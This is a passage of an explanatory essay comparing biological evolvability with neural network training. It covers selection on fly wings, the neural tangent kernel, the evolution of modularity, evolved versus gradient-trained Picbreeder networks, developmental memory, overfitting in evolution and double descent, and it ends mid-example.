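Two studies from 2026 suggest how selection could slow the evolution of wing shape without acting on each aspect of it. Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, simulated populations with the measured M and applied selection only to wing size. Many mutations affect both size and shape, so selection on size also removed variation in shape. The simulations reproduced the match between M, G and R. Shape diverged about 100 times more slowly than under drift,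 compared with 10,000 times more slowly in real wings, although stronger selection would slow divergence further. Of the traits Cai compared in real flies, wing size has the least genetic variance relative to its mutational input, as expected if selection acts mainly on size.

Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, measured selection directly by comparing the wings and reproductive success of 1,806 flies in the laboratory. Flies with unusual wing shapes had fewer offspring relative to their competitors, and the effect was much stronger in males. The researchers think this is probably because mutations that alter the wing also do harm elsewhere, and that the wings themselves contributed little. Flying well should matter little in a small vial, and flies without the usual cross-veins did no worse than others.

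Selection of the measured strength can account for the small differences between species only if the effective population size is around 140, or at most about 5,000. Some estimates for *D. melanogaster* exceed a million, and for populations that large the model would predict less divergence than is observed. Selection of this strength would also erase resemblances between related species within thousands of generations.

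Together, these results make selection the likely reason for the slow pace, but they do not explain why mutation produces more variation in some directions than in others. Cai takes M as given, while Brändén and De Lisle think development is a main cause of its pattern. Whether selection shaped that development is still an open question.

### The corresponding equation for a network

Training a neural network on one input also changes its outputs for others, much as selection on a lizard's hind legs changes its front legs. Let f be the list of a network's outputs on several inputs. The matrix J holds the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, so a small change Δw in the weights changes the outputs by JΔw. Gradient descent with step size η sets Δw to −ηJᵀg, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged, and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. For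 small steps, therefore:

Δf = −ηJJᵀg = −ηKg

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel. Each entry measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. The minus sign appears because training lowers the loss, whereas selection raises fitness.

A network that outputs wx + b, with weights w and b, has the kernel xx′ + 1 for two inputs x and x′. Suppose its output for the input 1 is too low, the slope of the loss with respect to that output is −1, and the step size is 0.1. One gradient step then raises both weights by 0.1. The output for 1 rises by 0.2, and the output for 2 rises by 0.3, even though no training example had the input 2. The output for −1 doesn't change.

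K has the same position in its equation as G has in Lande's, but it measures something closer to M, and G has no true counterpart in a single network. If every weight received a small independent random change with variance s, the covariance matrix of the resulting changes in output would be sK. K therefore describes the variation that random weight changes would produce, just as M describes the variation that mutations produce.

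In the example above, the kernel contains no weights, so training never changes it. A network with a fixed kernel can fit new data, but what it learns from one input always carries over to other inputs in the same way. Very wide networks have a nearly fixed kernel when their weights are scaled in certain ways. In feature learning, the kernel changes during training, and the network becomes more responsive to some features of its input than to others.

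Two small networks show the difference. Each receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂.

- The fixed-kernel network outputs c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, and its weights are c₁ and c₂. However long it trains, a given error changes the two coefficients equally easily.
- The feature-learning network outputs a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and has four weights. Each coefficient is a product like the earlier ab, so for a given error, a small step changes it in proportion to the sum of its two weights' squares.

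Suppose all four weights of the second network start at 0.1, so both sums of squares are 0.02. The network trains on examples in which x₂ is always zero and the desired output is x₁. Gradient descent raises a₁ and b₁ to about 1 and does not change the other two weights. The first sum is now 2, while the second is still 0.02. On a later task, the network can correct its response to x₁ 100 times faster than it can make the same correction to its response to x₂. Training has biased the network towards the kind of change that the earlier examples required.

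The biological counterpart of feature learning is a change in the genotype-phenotype map. In Draghi and Wagner's model, for example, a mutation that rotates one of an organism's arrows changes the directions in which later mutations can move the phenotype. Training with a fixed kernel is more like selection with a constant G.

### What the shared equation can establish

This correspondence has encouraged the bolder argument that evolution also tends to align common mutations with the changes that selection repeatedly favours. Suppose an environment alternately favours large, pale animals and small, dark ones. A lineage in which one common mutation changes both traits together will adapt sooner after each switch than a lineage that needs several rare mutations. If it is well adapted for an extra 50 generations in every 1,000, and poor adaptation reduces fitness by 10 per cent, its average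 advantage is 0.1 × 50/1,000, or 0.5 per cent per generation.

An advantage of that size could matter over long periods, but selection may have little chance to act on it because it comes later. In sexual species, recombination may separate a gene that makes mutations more useful from the mutations it helped to produce. So most changes that improve the supply of variation probably spread because they are immediately useful, or drift because they do almost no harm. An extra copy of a gene, for example, may be nearly harmless when it arises and acquire a new function much later. Selection for future usefulness is most plausible in asexual organisms, where a gene and the mutations it influences stay together. Simulated gene networks and laboratory bacteria have both evolved biases suited to conditions they had evolved in before, which shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common.

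Feature learning does not face this obstacle. In the example with four weights, the steps that reduced the present loss also made the first coefficient easier to change. This bias developed without competition among networks or a second task. In evolution, a mutation that improves a trait now does not necessarily make further useful changes to that trait more likely.

The similarity between the two equations is weak evidence of a deeper one. K appears in any system whose outputs depend smoothly on adjustable numbers, provided that small steps follow the slope of a loss. It appears even when fitting a straight line to data, as the network with two weights showed. Lande's equation has its own assumptions, including that parents pass on the effects of their genes additively. The shared form does justify applying the consequences of a single small step to both systems. In each, improving one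 trait or output can alter others, and some combinations of them change faster than others under equal pressure.

Neither equation describes how its matrix changes over time. A network's architecture, data and training method determine how K changes. M changes when mutations alter the effects of later mutations, and G also changes through selection, drift and recombination. The fly studies show that the pattern of M can match evolution over tens of millions of years, but not that selection created the match to help future adaptation. They therefore cannot show that training does anything similar.

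## Modularity in organisms and in trained networks

Pleiotropy, the effect of one gene on several traits, is common, but few genes seem to affect every trait. In a study of 70 skeletal traits in mice, the regions of the genome that influenced the skeleton affected five or six traits on average, and at most 38. These counts may be too low, because weak effects are hard to detect.

Modularity is organisation into parts with many connections inside them and few between them. A genotype-phenotype map is modular if most pleiotropic effects fall within groups of related traits, such as the parts of an eye. Separate developmental pathways do not guarantee a modular map. In Darwin's finches, one molecular pathway regulates beak length and another regulates beak depth, yet the genetic correlation between length and depth is about 0.2 in one species and 0.8 in another.

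A common measure for networks, Q, compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance:

Q = sum over all modules of [L/m − (D/2m)²]

Here m is the total number of connections, L is the number inside a module, and D is the number of connection ends at that module's nodes. Suppose six nodes form two triangles joined by one connection. Each triangle contains 3 of the 7 connections and has 7 of the 14 connection ends, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. If every node were connected to every other, no split would give a Q above zero. Researchers normally report Q for the best split they can find. Q describes only the wiring, so a high value does not show that the modules have separate functions.

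### When separate effects help

Wagner and Altenberg expected modularity to increase evolvability because a mutation that improves one function would do less damage to others. Whether modularity increases evolvability depends on the size of the mutations and which traits need to change.

Suppose an organism has five traits. Four have their best values, and the fifth is 1 unit too low. The organism's misfit, the sum of the squared distances from the best values, is 1. In a modular organism, each of five genes affects a different trait, while in a pleiotropic organism, each gene affects all five traits. A mutation in a gene shifts every trait that gene affects by the same amount, up or down at random.

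| Size of the shift | Modular organism | Pleiotropic organism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% of mutations help, and misfit falls to 0.25 | No mutation helps, and misfit rises to at least 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 10% of mutations help, and misfit falls to 0.81 | 50% of mutations help, and misfit falls to 0.85 |

Large mutations can help only the modular organism, because in the pleiotropic one the damage to four good traits outweighs the gain in the fifth. Small mutations are helpful five times as often in the pleiotropic organism as in the modular one, since any of its genes can affect the trait that needs to change.

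Modularity is also a disadvantage when traits need to change together, as when selection favours longer hind and front legs in the lizards. Evolvability depends on whether the traits that mutations change together are also the ones that selection favours changing together.

### Where modules could come from

Modules might evolve because they make later adaptation easier, because they have some immediate benefit, or because mutation tends to produce them. As with developmental bias, the weakness of the first explanation is that the benefit is delayed.

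Selection can sometimes separate two traits without that delay. Suppose each trait has a variance of 1, and a gene has two versions that do not affect the traits' averages. The traits are uncorrelated with the first version and have a correlation of 0.7 with the second. The variance of the difference between the traits is 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation, so it is 2 for the first version and 0.6 for the second. If the traits follow a normal distribution and only animals whose difference is at least 1.4 above average survive, about 16 per cent of animals with the first version survive, and about 4 per cent with the second. The first version therefore spreads at once. If selection favoured an increase in both traits, the second version would spread instead.

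*Directional selection can drive the evolution of modularity in complex traits* reports a similar effect in simulated populations. Selection that pushed traits in particular directions restructured their genetic variation into modules. Random drift was poor at producing modules. Selection that kept traits where they were was also poor at it, but helped maintain existing patterns.

Modules can also be useful to an individual during its life. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi simulated neural networks that had to learn both what an object was and where it was. Evolution determined which neurons were connected, and each network then learned the strengths of the connections. The two tasks interfered with each other when a network learned them through the same neurons, and networks with separate parts for the two tasks evolved. In simulated RNA, modules arose as a side effect of selection for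 stable folding, because the changes that made the molecule stable also made its parts less dependent on each other.

Mutation itself may favour modules. When a gene is duplicated, the copy starts with the same interactions as the original, and the two can then lose different ones. Simulated protein networks that grow this way become modular, but only if interactions appear and disappear at rates within a narrow range. Carp and their relatives have two copies of the gene fgfr1, one of which is needed only for scale development. These fish have repeatedly lost their scales through mutations in that copy, whereas in other fish such mutations in fgfr1 would also damage vital functions.

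Duplication explains how a function can become separate, but not why modules tend to match useful functions. In a comparison of six mammal species, forelimb and hindlimb lengths were correlated in every species except the bat, whose forelimbs are wings. This pattern suggests that selection helped separate the two.

### Goals that switch but share parts

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed by simulation that a changing environment can produce modules. They evolved circuits made of identical logic gates, each of which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. Mutations rewired the gates, and fitness depended on how well a circuit computed a given function of four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. The first goal was to output 1 if exactly one of X and Y was 1 and exactly one of Z and W was 1. When this goal stayed fixed, evolving a circuit that met it took about 9,000 generations on average. The resulting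 circuits were not modular, even though the goal had two separable parts.

Kashtan and Alon then switched every 500 generations between this goal and a second one, which replaced "and" with "or". For the inputs 1, 0, 1 and 1, for example, the first comparison gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the correct output is 0 under the first goal and 1 under the second. The evolved circuits had a separate part for each comparison and another that combined the results. After a switch, a circuit needed only a few mutations to its wiring to meet the new goal. Kashtan and Alon found similar results with small neural networks.

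These modularly varying goals must share subproblems, so that a part that solves one subproblem remains useful after the goal switches. They must also switch often enough that a circuit gains little from a solution that suits only the current goal. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied both the modules and the faster evolution in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

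The modules last only while the goals keep switching, since many non-modular circuits meet a fixed goal just as well. Alternating goals do not always produce modules, however. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks whose target pattern of gene activity alternated. Modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes had to match the alternating target.

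It is uncertain how often natural environments change in the required way. An early comparison found that bacteria from more variable habitats had more modular metabolic networks. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* re-examines that result.

### A cost on connections

Modules can also evolve under a single, fixed goal if connections put an organism at a disadvantage. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and signals take longer to travel along longer ones. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether such disadvantages alone would produce modules. They evolved small neural networks whose eight inputs were the pixels of a simple retina. Certain patterns on the left half counted as objects, and slightly different patterns counted on the right half. The researchers scored each network on whether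 it correctly reported, for all 256 possible images, if there was an object on both sides.

Each treatment had 50 trials, and each trial evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. Mutations added or removed connections and changed their strengths. In one treatment, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Connection cost counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks, so performance remained more important.

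| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

To see why selection for performance alone did not produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found perfect networks at many levels of modularity, so selection for performance did not favor modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. A cost based on the number of connections had much the same effect as one based on their length. Combining a connection cost with switching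 goals raised modularity further.

In a control experiment without a connection cost, mutations that removed a connection were ten times as common as those that added one, but the networks did not become sparser or more modular. Selection presumably kept the connections that the networks were using, while a connection cost favored solutions that needed fewer.

The connection cost also increased modularity on a task that could not be divided, reporting whether any four pixels were on, but by less than on the divisible task. Some of the modularity measured by Q may therefore reflect economical wiring rather than a division of labour. For the divisible task, the separation of left and right inputs is better evidence of functional modules than Q.

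The adaptation times do not isolate the effect of modularity either, because the networks that evolved with a connection cost also had fewer connections to adjust, and the cost still applied while they adapted. Clune and colleagues did show that one immediate selection pressure can produce both modules and faster adaptation without selection for future adaptability.

### Tangled parts in trained networks

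Gradient descent can find a network with exactly the same outputs as an evolved one but a very different internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares such pairs using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, which makes the network's internal steps visible.

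The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next generation, and the software mutated the networks that generated them. Networks began small and gained neurons and connections over time. Nobody set a target, and visitors could continue from pictures that others had published. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

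Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into a standard layered form without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network of the same form, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The two networks produced pictures that looked the same. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output.

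The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made an eye wink. Changing a weight in the trained network distorted the skull and usually broke its symmetry. The evolved and trained networks that drew a butterfly differed in similar ways, as did those that drew an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, whereas weights in the trained one often changed the stem, body and colour together.

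Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing each half of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because things that should vary separately, such as the stem and colour of an apple, change together.

Entanglement corresponds to pleiotropy between unrelated traits, but fracture is a different problem. A network with one module for the left half of the skull and another for the right could have a high Q, yet widening both eyes would require two matching changes. But in the retina task, separating the two sides was useful because each side had its own patterns to recognise. A network that is easy to modify therefore needs shared parts for traits that should change together and separate parts for traits that should change independently.

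Trained networks with only a standard type of neuron were also disorganised, so an unusual mixture of neuron types does not explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the meaningful features were spread across combinations of neurons. They looked at such combinations and changed many weights together in random directions, but the trained network's skull still lacked the orderly variation of the evolved one.

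The cause is harder to identify because the two methods differed in much more than the use of gradients. Picbreeder had no target, started with small networks and relied on human taste. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked whether setting a target in advance is harmful. According to Kumar and colleagues, when the same evolutionary algorithm had to match existing Picbreeder images, it produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

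Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result from a version in which AI agents replaced the human visitors and again had no target. When the researchers disturbed the networks' weights, a skull the agents evolved changed more smoothly than one trained by gradient descent. But its features were less cleanly separated than those of the human-bred skull, so people's choices may also have contributed to that separation.

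This evidence comes from a few pictures, and the original three were among the notable successes of a site that produced thousands. It also covers only weight changes made one at a time or at random, whereas gradient descent changes all the weights in a coordinated way. Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured and entangled networks should be harder to train further, but the comparisons of weight changes do not measure how fast either kind of network learns a new picture.

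### Signs of modules in larger models

The evidence for large language models is more indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. They take this as a sign that the model used different procedures to add different kinds of object. However, a single addition procedure could also give these results if the model sometimes passed it the wrong numbers.

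GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but correct answers do not show that a model has one shared procedure, just as a perfect skull does not show that its network represents symmetry. Researchers have to examine the computation itself, and Kumar and colleagues review several studies that did. A model trained on legal moves in the board game Othello tracked the board, but partly through rules that applied only to particular squares. One such rule updated three specific squares when a player had just moved to A4 and the next two squares in that line were occupied. Other work found that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum from approximate values.

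These findings are better evidence of fracture than of an absence of modules, because a rule that applies only to certain squares may still be quite separate from the rest of the network. The Othello model seems to lack a general rule that it can reuse on every part of the board. The studies do not show how common such fragmentation is across a large model's abilities, or whether it declines as models grow.

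Some large models have separate parts by design. A mixture-of-experts network sends each piece of input to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Kumar and colleagues point out that this might keep different abilities apart, but might also force several experts to learn the same skill. Built-in divisions therefore do not show whether training would have produced useful modules without them.

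### Which conditions ordinary training meets

Ordinary training has no close equivalent of the connection cost. The nearest is weight decay, which shrinks the weights and in its simplest form acts as a penalty on their squares. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal, and the next neuron needs that signal at full strength. One connection with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two connections with weights of 0.5 have a combined penalty of 0.5. Weight decay therefore favours using both connections, whereas a fixed penalty per connection would favour using one. Standard networks also have no physical distances between neurons, so training doesn't penalise long connections more than short ones.

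Weight decay may still remove parts that a network no longer needs. In some small networks that first memorise their training examples and later learn a general rule, it seems to help remove the memorised answers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a similar process could unify fractured representations, but nobody knows how often such a process occurs in large models.

A language model's training data contain many tasks that share subproblems, which resembles modularly varying goals. But the tasks usually change from one step to the next, and each step is small, so the network learns a compromise instead of adapting to each goal in turn, as the circuits did over 500 generations. For example, if half the examples favour a weight of 1 and half favour 3, with equal squared penalties for missing either value, the weight settles near 2. Training in long, separate phases would be closer to the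 simulation, provided the phases alternated and shared subproblems.

How connections change may also matter. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to an interaction's strength with mutations that multiply the strength by one. When particular groups of inputs affected particular groups of outputs, only the multiplying mutations led to modules. Weak interactions tend to stay weak under multiplication. For example, an interaction with a strength of 0.01 stays close to zero if mutations change it by 10 per cent, but not if they add or subtract 0.1.

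Gradient descent can have a similar effect when several weights multiply together, as in the earlier feature-learning network. This could help keep unused connections weak, but the effect depends on the starting weights and on which connections the task uses. It did not give the trained skull network an orderly structure.

*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) describes the condition for modularity that ordinary training most clearly meets. In this account, modules arise when one genotype must produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions, and must gain new patterns without losing old ones. The goals do not have to alternate. A language model likewise uses one set of weights to write code, translate and do arithmetic, and its input indicates which is needed.

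Pressure to keep tasks from interfering with each other does not ensure that a network reuses the skills they have in common. As Kumar and colleagues note, a model learns calculus and basic arithmetic at the same time, so it may develop special arithmetic rules for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to reuse. Training on many tasks could then separate their functions but leave the model with several versions of the same skill, and improving one version would not improve the others.

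## Evolution as a process that generalises from past environments

The circuits that evolved under alternating goals adapted quickly when a familiar goal returned. Adapting quickly to goals that no ancestor had faced would be even more useful. Neural networks are trained only on past examples, but they often handle new ones well. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that learning theory can explain how evolution does something similar, even though selection seems unable to produce an ability whose benefit comes only later.

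### How regulatory links could store experience

In a gene regulatory network, the products of some genes raise or lower the activity of others. If mutations can change the strength of these links a little at a time, selection will tend to keep the changes that improve the organism. A neural network can learn in the same way, by changing one connection at random and keeping the change if the output improves. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that the changes kept this way go in the same direction as those a learning rule would calculate from the error, at least when only one connection changes at a time.

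The second premise is that links between genes can store correlations, as connections between neurons do. Under Hebb's rule, a simple model of learning in the brain, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. Selection can have the same effect on genes. If an environment favours high activity in two genes at once, a link through which one raises the other's activity is an advantage. The link remains after the environment changes, so a mutation that raises the first gene's activity still tends to raise the second's.

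Development therefore becomes biased towards combinations of traits that were useful in the past. This requires no foresight, because each link between traits spread for its benefit at the time. The bias helps in a new environment only if that environment favours some of the same combinations.

The argument also depends on the genotype-phenotype map. Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, point out that if each gene controls a single trait and there are no links, each environment overwrites the effects of the last one. Links can preserve information about several environments because they record which traits go together, and the same traits may go together in two environments that favour opposite values of them.

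### A network that remembers two patterns

*The evolution of phenotypic correlations and "developmental memory"* (Watson, Wagner and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated the mechanism in simulated gene networks. Loizos Kounios repeated part of the work in a thesis, using eight genes and two environments. In the table, a plus means the environment favours turning the gene on, and a minus means it favours turning the gene off.

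| Gene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| Pattern B | − | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |

The genotype sets the starting activity of every gene and the strength of every link between genes. The genes then regulate one another for ten steps to produce the adult phenotype. Fitness increases the more strongly each gene is switched on or off, as the environment favours. Over 800,000 generations, the environment switched every 2,000. Starting activities mutated more often than links, so they could adapt to each switch while the links changed slowly.

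Selection favours a mutation that makes the link from gene 1 to gene 6 slightly more positive in both environments. In environment A, gene 1 is on and pushes gene 6 further on, and in environment B, gene 1 is off and pushes gene 6 further off. Both changes raise fitness. A more positive link from gene 1 to gene 2 helps in A but does harm in B, because B favours gene 2 being on while gene 1 is off. Selection therefore raises that link in A and lowers it in B, and it stays near zero on average.

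Hebb's rule predicts the same outcome. Count "on" as 1 and "off" as −1, multiply the values of two genes in each pattern, and add the results:

- Genes 1 and 6: (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2
- Genes 1 and 7: (1 × −1) + (−1 × 1) = −2
- Genes 1 and 2: (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0

The links that evolved in the simulation were positive, negative and near zero in the places where the rule predicts.

Suppose the links have exactly these values and the organism starts with pattern A. Genes 1, 6 and 7 affect only themselves and one another, and each has a self-link of 2. If a mutation turns gene 1 off at the start of development, the total input to gene 1 is (2 × −1) + (2 × 1) + (−2 × −1), which equals 2. Because this is positive, gene 1 turns back on and the mutation has no lasting effect. If a second mutation also turns gene 6 off, the input to gene 7 is (−2 × −1) + (−2 × −1) + (2 × −1), which also equals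 2, so gene 7 turns on even though neither mutation changed it directly. The organism then develops pattern B. In Kounios's simulated network, changing two of these three genes also caused the third to change during development.

This tendency of development to reproduce phenotypes that selection favoured in the past is called developmental memory. Eight genes that are either on or off allow 256 patterns, but with these links every pattern develops into A, B or one of their mirror images, in which each on gene is off and each off gene is on. The mirror images are useless, and they arise because the links record only whether genes match. The memory also makes the organism robust to single mutations, so fitness rises slowly at first after a switch. It then rises steeply, and populations recover much faster late in the simulation than at the beginning.

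Stronger links had an immediate benefit in this model partly because the starting activities had an upper limit, while fitness kept rising with adult activity. Many real traits instead have an optimal value. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* describes simulations of traits whose optima moved over the generations. The effects of mutations on two traits became more correlated when the traits' optima moved together, but not when they moved independently. The effect therefore doesn't depend on selection for ever stronger activity.

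Kounios and colleagues tested whether evolution can find new phenotypes as well as recall old ones, using 100 genes and a fitness landscape with many peaks, most of them mediocre. The peaks resembled each other because the same interactions between pairs of traits produced all of them. Populations with one gene per trait got stuck on lower peaks and never found the best phenotype in 1,000 attempts. Populations with a regulatory network that had already evolved for a long time on the landscape found it from all 1,000 starting points. Kounios and colleagues note that this would fail on a truly random landscape, where good phenotypes have nothing in common.

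Selection may not be the only process that strengthens links between genes. *Evolution and Learning* (Livnat and Papadimitriou, 2016), a reply to Watson and Szathmáry, adapts the usual summary of Hebb's rule, "fire together, wire together", to "used together, fused together". Gene fusion is a mutation that joins two genes into one. If genes that are active together were also more likely to fuse, mutation itself would cause some of the strengthening that Watson and Szathmáry attribute to selection. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) goes further, arguing that gene networks and ecosystems could store patterns and generalise from them without any selection, and that selection might sometimes only preserve the results.

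### New goals made of familiar parts

The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart use the term facilitated variation for the way an organism's construction turns random mutations into potentially useful changes. For example, many different mutations can alter the level of one growth signal and so change the shape of a finch's beak, while the beak still works. In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon asked what kind of environment would produce this property. They evolved logic circuits and RNA molecules, some under a fixed goal and others under modularly varying goals, which combine the same subgoals in different ways over time.

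The varying goals for circuits resembled those that Kashtan and Alon had used in 2005, but changed every 20 generations. Populations that had evolved under these varying goals usually needed only one or two mutations to meet an earlier goal again. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal needed about five times as many mutations and about a dozen times as many generations to meet that same goal, which was new to them.

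Parter and colleagues then mixed equal numbers from both histories and gave them a goal that neither had faced. When the goal combined familiar subgoals in a new way, descendants of the varying-goal population took over in about 75 per cent of runs with circuits and 68 per cent with RNA. When one subgoal was new, they took over in about 70 per cent of runs with circuits, but in RNA the varying-goal populations adapted no faster than the others. With randomly chosen circuit goals, each side won about half the time, which shows that the varying history had not made circuits better at adapting in general.

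The advantage came from the effects of mutations rather than from genetic diversity, which was lower in the varying-goal populations. In circuits, a mutation's median effect on parts other than its own was 0.01 after varying goals and 0.04 after a fixed goal, on a scale where 1 would mean that every output changed. Some positions in the genome also acted as triggers, where one mutation switched a whole part from one prepared state to another. In RNA, for example, changing one nucleotide could turn an open loop into a folded hairpin.

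When Parter and colleagues stopped varying the goal and gave smaller circuits a slight advantage, their measure of facilitated variation fell sharply within a few tens of generations. Circuits that had evolved under varying goals usually had more gates than the current goal required, so selection for smaller circuits removed the parts that made them adaptable.

### Overfitting to past environments

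A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, looked for the same problem in evolution. They simulated insect-like organisms with four body parts, each of which had two useful forms. They defined a class of eight body plans that combined these forms, and used three as the targets of selection. To test for generalisation, they gave the evolved networks random starting activities and recorded which body plans development produced.

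The result depended on how long each environment lasted:

| Generations per environment | Body plans that development produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three new members of the class |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

No rate of switching produced the whole class. With very fast switching, development settled on the form of each part that was most common among the targets. With very slow switching, the earliest environments shaped development so strongly that later ones had little effect.

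The researchers next fixed the period at 20,000 generations and followed the population. At first, development became better suited both to the three targets and to the class as a whole. Later it kept improving on the targets but became worse at producing the rest of the class, as happens in overfitting. Random noise in the targets only delayed this decline. Penalising strong links prevented it, but development still failed to produce one of the eight body plans. With a fixed penalty for each link, which favours having fewer links, development produced all eight.

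The type of penalty on links between traits can determine whether a network keeps accidental associations. Suppose two traits belong to the same body part and always match, so Hebb's rule gives them a link of 3 after three targets. Two traits from different parts happen to match in two targets and differ in the third, so their link is 1. A penalty proportional to strength might halve both links to 1.5 and 0.5, which keeps the accidental association. A penalty that instead subtracts 1.5 from every link, stopping at zero, leaves 1.5 and 0. The network then keeps each part intact and can combine the parts freely.

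When the penalty per link was too high, the networks stored nothing useful. The parts in this task were independent by design, which suits a network with few links, and Kouvaris and colleagues expect sparse links to outperform weak ones in tasks of that kind. In networks trained by gradient descent, ordinary weight decay corresponds to the penalty on link strength, which was the less effective of the two.

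Selection may also limit overfitting without an explicit penalty on complexity. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) starts from the replicator equation, in which a type's share of the next generation is proportional to its present share times its fitness. Bayesian learning has the same form, because the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times how well it predicted the latest evidence. Bayesian learning tends to avoid needlessly complex hypotheses, so selection should tend to do the same among organisms.

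Suppose a simple type of organism has a fitness of 0.6 in every generation. One complex type has a fitness of 0.9 in odd generations and 0.2 in even ones, and another has the reverse. In each generation, the fittest type is a complex one. But over two generations, the simple type's population is multiplied by 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, while each complex type's is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. The complex types do worse because each is adapted to conditions that do not last, which Rappeport and Nitzan call overfitness.

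In their simulations, each organism was a formula for responding to environmental signals, and its complexity was the number of adjustable values in the formula, up to nine. Over 1,000 generations, the dominant organisms usually came to match the complexity of the environment's rule. When the rule changed often, simpler organisms became dominant because the best complex type had too little time to become common.

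This seems to conflict with the finding that frequent switching helped circuits generalise. The results differ because Parter and colleagues reused the same subgoals, whereas Rappeport and Nitzan drew each new rule at random, so adapting to earlier rules gave no information about the next one. Rappeport and Nitzan's main model also has no mutation, so it shows which existing types selection will favour but does not test Watson and Szathmáry's central claim that development will come to produce better variants.

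### What selection cannot find

In 2006, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant first published a mathematical theory of the limits of evolution. In this theory, each organism computes a function of its inputs, and its performance depends on how often its answer agrees with that of an ideal function. In every generation, a limited number of mutants are tested on a limited sample of situations. One of the beneficial mutants, picked at random, replaces the original, or a neutral one does if none is beneficial. A class of functions is evolvable if this process can get close to any ideal function in the class without needing resources that grow explosively with the size of the problem. When all combinations of inputs are equally common, simple rules such as "respond if it is warm and wet" are evolvable, but parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of certain inputs are on, are not.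 For example, if the ideal parity function depends on three inputs and an organism has the right rule for two of them, it is correct when the third is off and wrong when it is on. It therefore scores 50 per cent, and selection cannot favour it over an organism that guesses. A computer can learn parity from examples by solving equations, so evolution in Valiant's sense is weaker than learning in general. The theory assumes a fixed ideal function, so it covers whether selection can reach one target but not whether past targets make later ones easier to reach.

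### Whether larger regulatory networks generalise better

Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, argues that complex organisms can generalise well, even though having many adjustable parts might be expected to cause overfitting. The argument is based on double descent, a phenomenon discovered in artificial networks. As a network gets larger, its error on new data first falls, because it can represent more of the true pattern. The error then rises and peaks near the size at which the network can only just fit every training example. Beyond that size the error falls again, and very large networks often do better than small ones. Error can also fall, rise and fall again as a single large network trains.

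A small example shows how extra weights can help. Suppose the correct output is always 0, but the only training example is wrongly labelled 1.

- A network with one weight multiplies it by an input, which is 0.1 in this example. To fit the example, the weight must be 10. In a new case where the input is 1, the network outputs 10.
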